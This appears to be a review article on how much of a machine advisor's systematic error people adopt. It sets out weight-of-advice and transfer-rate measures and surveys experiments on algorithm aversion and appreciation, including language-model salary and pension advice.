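# How Far People Adopt the Systematic Errors of Machine Advisors, and What Reduces It

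## What it means to absorb an advisor's skew, and how it is measured

A machine advisor is software that recommends an answer to a person who still makes the decision. It may be a program that puts a risk score next to a defendant's name or a diagnosis next to a scan, or a chatbot that someone asks what salary to request. All machine advisors make mistakes, and some repeatedly err in the same direction. People who take their advice may adopt all, part, or none of that error. If a system runs ten points too high, its users' decisions could run ten points too high, four points too high, or not too high at all.

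Errors in salary advice are easy to see. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that four language models advising job candidates on what to ask for recommended an average of $5,820 more for men than for women. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for a Claude model. In one of the paper's studies, only the candidate's name signalled gender. Two candidates who differ only in their names should get the same figure, so when the figures differ, at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the models recommend too much for men or too little for women.

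A skew is an error that points the same way across cases. A model may also make random errors, giving somewhat different figures when it answers the same question twice, but these differences cancel over many questions. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, random error and a third component, here called skew, which is the error that remains once the random fluctuations have averaged out. Most researchers call this bias, but this report uses "skew" to distinguish the advisor's error from the biases of the people who listen to it.

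Skew is usually specific to a class of cases, so an overall average can hide it. A model that adds $3,000 to its estimate for every man and subtracts $3,000 for every woman has a mean error of zero when there are equal numbers of men and women.

People also respond differently to systematic and random errors of the same average size. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 120 participants what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud travelled from left to right. Each participant worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one scattered around the correct answer with a standard deviation of 30, which gave it the same average absolute error as the skewed one. Participants initially overestimated by 0.62 points on their own, which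 was not statistically different from zero. When they worked with the skewed algorithm, their own estimates were 2.66 points too high. With the noisy one, their estimates were 1.15 points too high, which was not a reliable change from their initial estimates.

### One advisor, many users

The difference matters more as more people use the same advisor. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each score one application from 0 to 100, and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Any single score may well be off by several points, but the average of all 1,000 errors has a standard deviation of only 10/√1000, or about 0.3, because the high and low scores offset each other.

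If every reviewer then consults the same advisor, which always recommends the correct score plus 5, and moves 0.4 of the way from their own score to the recommendation, the average error becomes 0.4 × 5 = 2. The 0.4 is roughly the weight that *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured for advice from a personal AI system. Hiring ten times as many reviewers would shrink the original 0.3 to 0.1 but would not reduce the 2.

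This skew is hard for reviewers to notice because each of them has become more accurate. The random part of a reviewer's error falls from 10 to 6, and even with the skew of 2 added, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3. A reviewer who checked their own record would correctly conclude that the advisor helps. The damage appears only in the aggregate, such as in an institution's average award or the share of one group that clears a cut-off.

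An advisor with purely random errors would do no such damage over many applications, since it would rate some files too high and others too low. It could still mislead a whole committee judging a single file, because every member would receive the same wrong number.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Figures such as the 0.4 above come from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) gives an estimate, sees advice, and may then revise the estimate. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), for example, a student sees the names of two European Union capitals, estimates the distance between them by air in kilometres, and rates their confidence from 1 to 7. The student then sees the estimate of an advisor, supposedly an earlier participant who had ranked 7th out of 100, and enters a second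 estimate and confidence rating. The student repeats this with other pairs of cities, for 60 trials in all.

The program generated the advice without any real advisor, by raising or lowering the student's first answer by between 5% and 75%. This let the experimenters control exactly how far the advice was from that answer.

From the three numbers researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

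Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give a worked example. The judge first says 150, receives the advice 163, and settles on 155. The judge moved 5 of a possible 13 units, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first answer, 1 means the judge adopted the advice fully, and 0.5 means the judge settled halfway between the two.

Rearranging the formula shows that the final estimate is a weighted average: weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first estimate. Skew in the advice therefore carries into the final estimate in proportion to the weight. If the advice is 5 units too high and the judge gives it a weight of 0.38, as they would unskewed advice, the final estimate is 1.9 units higher than it would have been without the skew.

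An average weight may not match the weight that any individual gives to advice. In the model that Himmelstein and Budescu propose, a judge first chooses to decline the advice (weight 0), adopt it outright (weight 1) or compromise, and only compromise produces an intermediate weight. A group average of 0.4 could come from people who all move 40% of the way toward the advice, or from a group in which 40% copy the advisor and the rest ignore it.

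### Where the weight of advice fails

The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first estimate, so it is undefined when the two are equal and unstable when they are close. A judge who says 150, hears 151 and settles on 155 gets a weight of 5. One remedy is to drop such cases, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does for every gap below five units. But advice that agrees with the judge still has an effect. In the city-distance task, students kept their first answer about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it, and Schultze and colleagues found that confidence rose most in those cases. An advisor that shares its user's skew could therefore have a measured weight near zero and still make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

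Weights can also fall below 0, when a judge moves away from the advice, or above 1, when a judge overshoots it (*advice taking when the stakes are high*, 2025). With a first estimate of 150 and advice of 163, a final answer of 145 gives −0.38 and a final answer of 170 gives 1.54. Schultze and colleagues reported such values in under 5% of cases and followed the usual practice of counting negative weights as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. This probably does little harm with ordinary advice, but with a skewed advisor it hides the behaviour one would most like to see. A user who notices that the advisor always runs high, and lowers their estimate to compensate, is counted as having ignored the advice.

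In some decisions, such as whether to hire someone or whether a scan shows disease, an answer can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often answers match the advice or change after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions with AI help and describes the common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the advice. It overstates influence, since people would often have chosen the same option anyway. The switch fraction is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. In another task by Glickman and Sharot, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer in 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

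Newer measures improve on raw agreement by taking correctness into account. Relative AI reliance counts the cases where a user gives up a wrong first answer for correct advice, and relative self-reliance counts those where a user keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice. But neither measures the direction of the advisor's errors, so an advisor that is wrong at random and one that is always wrong about the same group could produce identical scores.

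Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue that the ratio creates several measurement problems and ties research to one experimental design, and they estimate the influence of advice by regression instead. The choice of method can change the estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the weight on a human expert's forecast was 0.44 by the ratio and 0.55 by a fitted model, although the 95% confidence interval for the second figure (0.37 to 0.71) includes the first.

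### The transfer rate

Comparing studies of skewed advisors calls for a measure that works for numbers and for choices, and that does not depend on a first answer. The transfer rate needs only three averages:

transfer rate = (average decision with the skewed advisor − average decision without it) ÷ (average recommendation − average decision without the advisor)

The transfer rate is 0 when the advisor does not change decisions and 1 when decisions move all the way to the recommendations. The experimenters do not report this rate, so every transfer rate given here is calculated from their published averages and has no confidence interval.

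In the dot experiment, participants' estimates were 0.62 points too high without an advisor and 2.66 points too high with the skewed algorithm, whose own answers were 24.96 points too high. The transfer rate is (2.66 − 0.62) ÷ (24.96 − 0.62), or about 0.08. The rate is low partly because participants gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer to that trial, so it measures only what they had absorbed from earlier trials. It drops to 0.06 if the baseline is instead the same people's estimates with the accurate algorithm, which were 1.26 points too high.

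For a choice between two options, the averages are proportions. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and participants were told to call it positive if most of the cells were a given colour, such as dark. Some participants saw only the sample, while others also saw a positive or negative label that they believed came from an AI system. The label was correct on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Someone who knew only that the system was right five times in six could not have known which kind of sample it got wrong.

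In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people without the label misclassified 6% of the samples of that type, and people with it misclassified 35%. The label was wrong on all of them, so the transfer rate is (0.35 − 0.06) ÷ (1 − 0.06), or 0.31. Both groups made almost no errors on the other types of sample, so the difference is hard to explain by anything but the advice. The same calculation gives about 0.16 for the first experiment, which tested psychology students in a laboratory, and 0.32 for the first phase of the third.

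Participants varied widely in how much of the skew they absorbed, so a rate of 0.31 does not mean that each absorbed about a third of it. Individual error rates in the assisted group had a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide implies that some people followed nearly every wrong label and many followed hardly any.

The transfer rate equals the average weight of advice if everyone gives the advice the same weight, however far it is from their own starting estimate. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose one judge starts 10 units below the advice and ignores it, while another starts 30 units below and moves halfway. Their weights are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. Together they have moved 15 of a possible 40 units, so the transfer rate is 0.38. The transfer rate is the relevant measure of how much skew reaches the final decisions, because it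 reflects the total distance moved.

### What a weight of advice cannot show by itself

Most measured weights come from experiments in which the advice had no skew. Schultze and colleagues placed the advice above the student's first estimate as often as below it, so there was no consistent direction for a student to notice. Users of a skewed advisor could notice a pattern and learn to correct for it, or they might get used to it and stop looking. The example of the 1,000 reviewers applies a weight of 0.4 from balanced advice to a constant skew, so it relies on the assumption that reviewers neither learn to correct for the skew nor become less watchful.

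Requiring a first answer creates a further difficulty, because it may itself change how much of an advisor's skew people adopt. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 made people decide before they saw the advice, and four showed the advice at once (some of these four were part of papers that used both arrangements). Many tools outside the laboratory also give advice before people have decided. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request has often not settled on a number beforehand, and a label printed above a scan is visible from the start, as it was for Vicente and Matute's participants. If answering first does change adoption, the standard design would misstate how much people adopt from such tools.

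People can also arrive at the same weight for different reasons. One possible reason is automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, and so miss its errors. A person who compares two estimates and moves 40% of the way toward the advisor's has an average weight of 0.4, but so does a person who copies four recommendations in ten without looking at the case.

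The source of the advice may matter too. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person, and algorithm aversion means giving it less weight for the same reason. A high weight on a machine's advice is evidence of neither, since the advice may be good. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of the content, an experimenter has to present the same advice once as a machine's and once as a person's.

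## How much weight people give to advice, and how the size of the skew changes it

In judge-advisor experiments, people typically move a little over a third of the way from their first estimate to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). At that weight, an advisor whose estimates are always 10 points too high would raise its users' estimates by 3.9 points.

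The interval is narrow because the pool is large, but individual experiments differed far more. Based on the published variances, the average weight in a new experimental condition could easily fall between about 0.07 and 0.71.

Bailey and colleagues tested several characteristics together to explain this spread, and only the description of the advisor had a reliable effect of its own. The average weight was 0.48 when experimenters described the advisor in a way that suggested good advice, for example as an expert, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. A bad reputation therefore reduced an advisor's influence surprisingly little. The actual accuracy of the advice predicted its weight when analysed alone, but the researchers could code accuracy for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the joint analysis. Age, gender and national culture made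 no detectable difference, although very few participants were children or over 65.

When participants knew nothing in particular about the advisor, they gave its advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on uncertain or subjective ones, such as sales forecasts and ratings. Deciding what salary to request or whom to interview is more like forecasting sales than estimating a distance, so 0.39 may be too low for much of the advice people get from machines.

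Other features of the evidence suggest that 0.39 is too high. Small studies with low weights seem to be missing from the published record, and counting negative weights as 0 can only raise the average. Most participants also dealt with an anonymous advisor through a computer, and the main literature search dates from February 2020, before general-purpose chatbots. Whether people weigh advice differently because it comes from a machine is a separate question.

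Higher stakes do not seem to make people more resistant to advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* covers 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show who could win up to about $10,000 by estimating such things as how far a cow walks in a day. They gave an average weight of 0.58 to the 147 pieces of advice they received. But they chose when to ask for help, and some of the advice was the average answer of viewers in their home town, so the stakes may not explain this weight. The same article cites an experiment in which general practitioners gave a weight of 0.54 to a validated risk algorithm when estimating the probability that hypothetical patients had cancer.

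### Why people favour their own estimate

If a judge and an advisor are equally good and make independent errors, the judge will be most accurate by averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice less weight than this, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky explain that judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but usually know little or nothing of the advisor's reasons, so their own estimate seems better supported even when an outside observer would rate the two equally.

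People often keep their own estimates even when they see several others. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students for the dates of historical events, showed them two, four or eight estimates by other students, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The students left 38% to 40% of their first estimates unchanged, almost regardless of how many opinions they saw. Fewer than 5% of those first estimates were correct. The advice still reduced their average error by 27% to 33%, but taking the median of all the estimates, including their own, would have reduced it further.

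This kind of discounting gives some protection against a skewed advisor, even though the judge hasn't noticed anything wrong with the advice. The judge gives it less weight because it is someone else's, and would discount an unskewed advisor's advice in the same way.

### Ignoring, blending and copying

The average of 0.39 combines people who ignore the advice, people who copy it and people who blend it with their own estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu proposed a dual-hurdle model, which separates how often people do each of these from how far those who blend move toward the advice.

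In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (2026), Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Blending was the most common response overall, and copying was fairly rare. The mix varied widely between studies and between people, and in some studies participants ignored the advice more often than they blended it.

The mix of responses to advice matters when a decision depends on a cut-off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of reviewers ignore an advisor, 10% copy it and 60% move 48% of the way towards it, which gives an average weight of 0.39. The advisor scores every applicant 10 points too high, the pass mark is 60, and the reviewers would have given the correct score on their own. If an applicant deserves 52, the three groups give 52, 62 and 56.8, so the 10% who copy the advisor pass the applicant wrongly. If every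 reviewer had moved 39% of the way, they would all have given 55.9 and nobody would have made that mistake. If an applicant deserves 56, the reviewers who copy the advisor and those who move partway, 70% in total, pass the applicant wrongly, whereas a uniform move of 39% would give 59.9, just below the pass mark.

### The weight that makes a user most accurate

Egocentric discounting looks like a mistake when the advice is unskewed. With a skewed advisor, it is less obvious how much weight a sensible user should give. Let the judge's errors average zero with a standard deviation of sj. Let the advisor's random errors have a standard deviation of sa, and let the advisor also run b too high every time. If w is the weight of advice, the error in the final estimate is

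(1 − w) × judge's error + w × (advisor's random error + b)

If the judge's errors are independent of the advisor's, the products of the two average out to zero when this expression is squared, which leaves

mean squared error = (1 − w)² × sj² + w² × (sa² + b²)

More weight on the advice shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when (1 − w) × sj² = w × (sa² + b²). Solving for w gives

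w = sj² ÷ (sj² + sa² + b²)

Suppose a judge's estimates have a standard deviation of 20, and an advisor's have a standard deviation of 10 and a skew of 10. The best weight on the advice is then 400 ÷ (400 + 100 + 100), or 0.67, so a judge who cares only about accuracy will adopt two thirds of the skew. The table compares this weight with others, using the root-mean-square error as the typical error.

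| What the user does | Weight | Skew taken in | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Gives it the average laboratory weight | 0.39 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Gives it the most accurate weight | 0.67 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Copies it | 1 | 10 | 14.1 |

Even copying the advice is better than ignoring it here. People who give advice the average weight found in laboratory studies adopt almost 3 points less skew than they would at the most accurate weight, but their typical error is larger.

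An institution that wants its average decision to be right would give the advice much less weight. Averaging n cases divides the random parts of the squared error by n but does not reduce the skew, so the best weight becomes sj² ÷ (sj² + sa² + n × b²), provided the errors are independent from case to case. For the average of 100 cases, that is 400 ÷ 10,500, or 0.04, compared with 0.67 for someone who wants to get each case right. If the user knows the skew and can subtract it, the best weight on the corrected advice is 0.8 for both goals, the typical error falls to 8.9, and none of the skew remains in the decision.

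The calculation also assumes that the judge has no skew. A judge whose estimates were too low would gain more from an advisor whose estimates were too high, because the two skews would partly cancel. If both were too high by the same amount, no weight between 0 and 1 would remove the error.

The best weight falls as the skew grows. With the same standard deviations, it is 0.44 for a skew of 20 and 0.19 for a skew of 40. The skew a user takes in, which is the weight times the advisor's skew, peaks at 8.9 when the advisor's skew is about 22, then falls to 7.6 when it is 40. An ideally calibrated user would therefore take in the most skew from a moderately skewed advisor. Real users rarely know how skewed an advisor is, but they can see how far its advice is from their own estimate.

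### How weight changes with distance

Psychologists long believed that people give less weight to advice the further it is from their own view. In Yaniv's earlier experiments on historical dates, participants gave near advice the most weight, intermediate advice less and far advice the least. The idea came from research on attitude change. Yaniv and Milyavsky describe a 1966 experiment by Bochner and Insko, in which persuasive messages recommended different amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none. As the recommendations became more extreme, people moved a smaller fraction of the way towards them, thought of more counterarguments and were more inclined to disparage the source.

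A falling weight does not by itself protect anyone from a large skew, because a small fraction of a large gap can exceed a large fraction of a small one. Suppose the judge's first estimate is correct, the advice is too high by b, and the weight is 0.5 − 0.01b:

| Skew (b) | Weight | Shift in the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

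The shift peaks at a skew of 25, and a skew of 40 does no more harm than a skew of 10. If people behaved this way, severe skews would partly limit their own effect, and moderate ones would be the main worry. Social judgment theory, the account of attitude change that Yaniv drew on, predicts such a peak, and some early studies of attitudes found one.

Schultze and colleagues objected that Yaniv's three bands of distance were too coarse to show how weight changes with distance, so they varied the distance in steps of 5%. Weight was low for the nearest advice, rose steeply, and then declined slowly, but the size of the shift kept growing. In their third experiment, 39 students estimated distances between capitals and received advice up to 150% above their first answers. The shift increased in a nearly straight line across that range. When the students believed the advisor was competent, the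 published coefficients imply that the weight fell by only 0.01 to 0.12 as the gap widened from 50% to 150%. (The range is wide because the coefficients are rounded.) In the illustrative formula above, the weight reaches zero long before the gap reaches 150%.

The students took the advisor's ability into account. When they believed the advisor had ranked 78th out of 100 instead of 7th, they gave the advice 11 percentage points less weight on average, and they ignored moderately distant advice in almost 40% of trials instead of about 20%. But more distant advice produced larger shifts with both advisors. A fourth experiment, with 104 students, compared continuous distances with four fixed ones and showed that Yaniv's use of categories had not changed how people responded.

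Within the range that researchers have tested, a larger gap moves people further, with no sign that the effect peaks and then declines. This may not hold where people know the subject better. Most people only vaguely know the distance from Lisbon to Riga, so an answer more than twice their own may still seem possible. Someone who knows what their job normally pays would probably reject a figure that was 150% too high. Hiring experiments that compare moderate with severe skews test this more directly.

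A second opinion may also weaken the influence of extreme advice. In another experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky, 75 participants saw one estimate near their own and one three times as far away. The best single predictor of a participant's final answers was their own first estimate in 71% of cases, the near advice in 28% and the far advice in 1%. The pattern was less clear among participants who knew little about the subject. By one of the paper's measures, they used the far advice more than the near advice. A user who knows little about a subject may therefore still be influenced by a badly skewed advisor, even when a better one is also available.

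### Two models' advice on the same pension

Two recent experiments measured how people respond to AI advice in particular. The first, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk in their workplace pensions. In spring 2024, each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, using a table of past returns and risk ratings. They then saw an AI system's recommended portfolio beside their own and could revise their choices. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

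The recommendations came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both among the most capable at the time. The researchers gave each model the same product information 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had half the money in two high-risk products, and GPT-4o's had a tenth in the same two. Each participant saw one of these portfolios, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it.

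The experiment shows how people respond when one advisor consistently recommends more risk than another, although nobody can say which model was skewed because there is no correct portfolio. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 0.37 times the difference between the two recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). This ratio resembles the transfer rate, but its baseline is a second advisor instead of no advisor. If a pension provider switched from one of these models to the other, its customers' choices would shift by a little over a third of the change in recommendations.

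The recommendations differed by 40 percentage points in the share of money they put into high-risk products, and the participants' final portfolios differed by 13.7 percentage points. Expected annual returns differed by 3.1 percentage points between the recommendations and by 1.2 between the final portfolios. Participants who received the riskier recommendation took on more risk, but their return relative to risk was not detectably better.

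About a fifth of the participants changed nothing. Among those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation they saw, and the average weight they gave it was 0.51. Across all participants, the average was 0.41, close to Bailey and colleagues' figure for advice in general. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 0.41 with the explanation and 0.32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

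Many participants overrated their own portfolios. About 27% thought that their original choice offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. This fits the idea that people discount advice because they overrate their own answers. But Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

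### Certain beliefs and contradictory advice

In the second experiment, the AI gave a verdict instead of a number. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces, half of which were of people over 21. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reaches its verdict.) Participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's verdict that the person was more likely over or more likely under 21, and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, one from before the verdict and one from after.

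Participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time, mostly when the AI agreed with them. They moved furthest when it contradicted a belief they had seemed sure of. Those who had put the probability at 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI's verdict was "over", and those who had put it at 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when the verdict was "under". Participants who were only slightly on the other side of 50% from the AI moved by about 8 points.

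Compared with Bayes' rule, participants moved much too far when they had seemed certain and much too little when they were unsure. The AI called 82.5% of the people over 21 "over", and 30% of the people under 21. If its errors are independent of the participant's, a verdict of "over" should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75, which raises a belief of 2.5% to only about 7% and a belief of 45% to 69%. Perhaps many of the participants who had seemed certain were less so than their answers implied, and admitted it when the AI contradicted them. A simple rule fitted the averages better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule did. Under this rule, people who already agree with the AI stay where they are, and people who disagree move 56% of the way to 50%.

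A study that recorded only yes-or-no decisions would miss these shifts. A person who goes from 2.5% to 31.8% still thinks the face belongs to someone under 21. Scored by which side of 50% they fell on, participants' answers were 61.8% accurate before the advice and 66.2% after it, while the AI's verdicts were 76.3% accurate. Participants gained less than a third of what they would have gained by copying every verdict.

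The AI also had a modest skew. It was wrong more often about people under 21, so it called 90 of the 160 faces "over" when only 80 were. As a result, 73% of its "over" verdicts were right, compared with 80% of its "under" verdicts. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how often the AI was right overall and for each age group, and repeated the age-group figures with every verdict. These participants revised their beliefs in almost the same way as the others.

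Afterwards, the informed participants estimated that the AI was right 71% of the time when its verdict was "over" and 62% of the time when it was "under". In fact, its "under" verdicts were right more often, so participants trusted the AI more in the direction in which it erred. They may have confused how often the AI recognises people over 21 with how often an "over" verdict is correct, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who had not seen the figures made the same mistake, with estimates of 65% and 58%.

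## Whether people weigh machine advice more than human advice

Lay people who know nothing about an advisor's record usually give the same advice somewhat more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In the experiments that established this, labeling the advice as an algorithm's raised its weight by 0.12 to 0.16. If the advice were always 10 points too high, that label would therefore raise users' estimates by an extra 1.2 to 1.6 points. But people can turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which was the topic of the first influential paper on the subject.

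### Abandoning a model after watching it

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play an admissions officer. Participants read the application details of real MBA students and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In a practice stage covering 15 students, one group made its own forecasts, one saw the model's, one did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone who practised saw the correct answer each time. All participants then made a single choice about whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten students.

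Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on this task, and 90–97% larger in two further experiments on ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

The effect varied in size. The published test statistics imply that watching both forecasters correlated with rejecting the model at 0.38 in the first experiment, 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, and 0.23 in an experiment where the other forecaster was another participant. Among people who had seen the model outperform the other forecaster, the correlations were lower, between 0.09 and 0.29, and the lowest could be due to chance.

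People became less confident in the model after seeing how it performed in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing how the human forecaster performed reduced confidence in the human in only one. Unrealistic expectations of the model may have contributed. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right.

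### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested the label itself. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164. An average of people's guesses is also the output of a very simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either. (Glickman and Sharot later separated label from content in a similar way, by swapping human and AI labels.)

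Logg and colleagues found the same pattern in three more comparisons. In each row of the table, both groups received identical advice.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight when advice came from people | Weight when it came from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' next chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
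| A person's weight, with a single human advisor | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations where the paper reports them in those units. They are small on the scale from 0 to 1 but large relative to the weight people give human advice, so people would adopt 43% to 76% more of an advisor's skew if the advisor were labeled an algorithm. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the outcome of the third experiment expected the opposite, that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight.

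Seventy US national security professionals and 301 lay people estimated the weight in the photograph and the probabilities of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. The lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, but the professionals gave little weight to either. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. The professionals would have adopted less of any systematic error in the advice, but only because they gave little weight to advice in general. They were a small group of volunteers, and most had no reason to know more than anyone else about car sales or a stranger's weight.

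### Whether people see the errors

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because only Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the correct answers. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not watched the model either preferred it or had no clear preference. On this account, people start out willing to use a machine and lose confidence when they see it fail.

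Recent experiments with chatbots support this. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students had given with 95% confidence on average.

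When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, 67% gave in to the chatbot with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record, which had given four wrong answers in a row. Students who did not get this feedback did not know those answers were wrong, and they were not clearly less likely to give in to the chatbot with the bad record. Of these students, 38% gave in to the chatbot with the good record and 48% to the one with the bad record, a difference that could be due to chance.

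In a fourth experiment, which provided feedback, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. Compared with a good record, a mixed record hurt the chatbots more than it hurt the humans, as research on algorithm aversion would predict. But the chatbots and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the 18-point gap may be due more to the chatbots' arguments than to what people think of machines.

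However, seeing an algorithm make errors does not always make people averse to its advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues report two preregistered studies that tried to reproduce this aversion. They gave participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and varied only whether the advice was labelled as an algorithm's or a human's. Participants still discounted the advice less when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

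The form of the decision may explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one source for all ten forecasts, so a slight loss of confidence could switch someone from always using the model to never using it. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant with the same loss of confidence can simply move their estimate a little less toward the advice. If this is right, aversion should matter more for decisions such as whether to buy a system than for how much weight people give its advice once they see it.

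### Whether the rival is oneself

Some of what looks like distrust of machines is people's preference for their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. In the group choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% staked their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the algorithm and their own estimate. The two groups were almost equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimates more than another participant's.

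An experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and others only for forecasts within 5. Participants with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were more confident in themselves than the others were, but no less confident in the model. People show the same egocentric discounting toward human advice.

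A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally prefer a human's recommendation when they have to decide whether to accept it, but rate human and AI content about equally when they do not. The preference for humans weakens when the matter has little personal relevance.

That last condition may help explain the results of Logg and colleagues, since estimates of chart positions and strangers' weights affect nobody's life. The distinction between deciders and bystanders does not explain the results, because participants made the estimates themselves, often with a prize for accuracy, and still favoured the algorithm.

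### Capability and personal treatment

The broadest attempt to reconcile the findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment; otherwise they prefer a human. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection, for example, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

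The studies covered 93 kinds of decision. Coders, not the original participants, rated each for AI's perceived capability and the need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). When the researchers replaced one or both ratings with how analytical or how emotional a task was, the combinations did not predict a preference for AI.

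The averages are still weak evidence about any particular system. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range that should contain 80% of new results. For tasks where the theory predicts appreciation, that range is −0.14 to 0.67 with eight outliers removed, so some studies of such tasks should still find a preference for humans.

The larger problem is that much of this evidence is about people's attitudes, not how far advice changes their decisions. The meta-analysis includes studies of how applicants react to automated interviews, how credible readers find computer-written news and how consumers respond to AI in restaurants.

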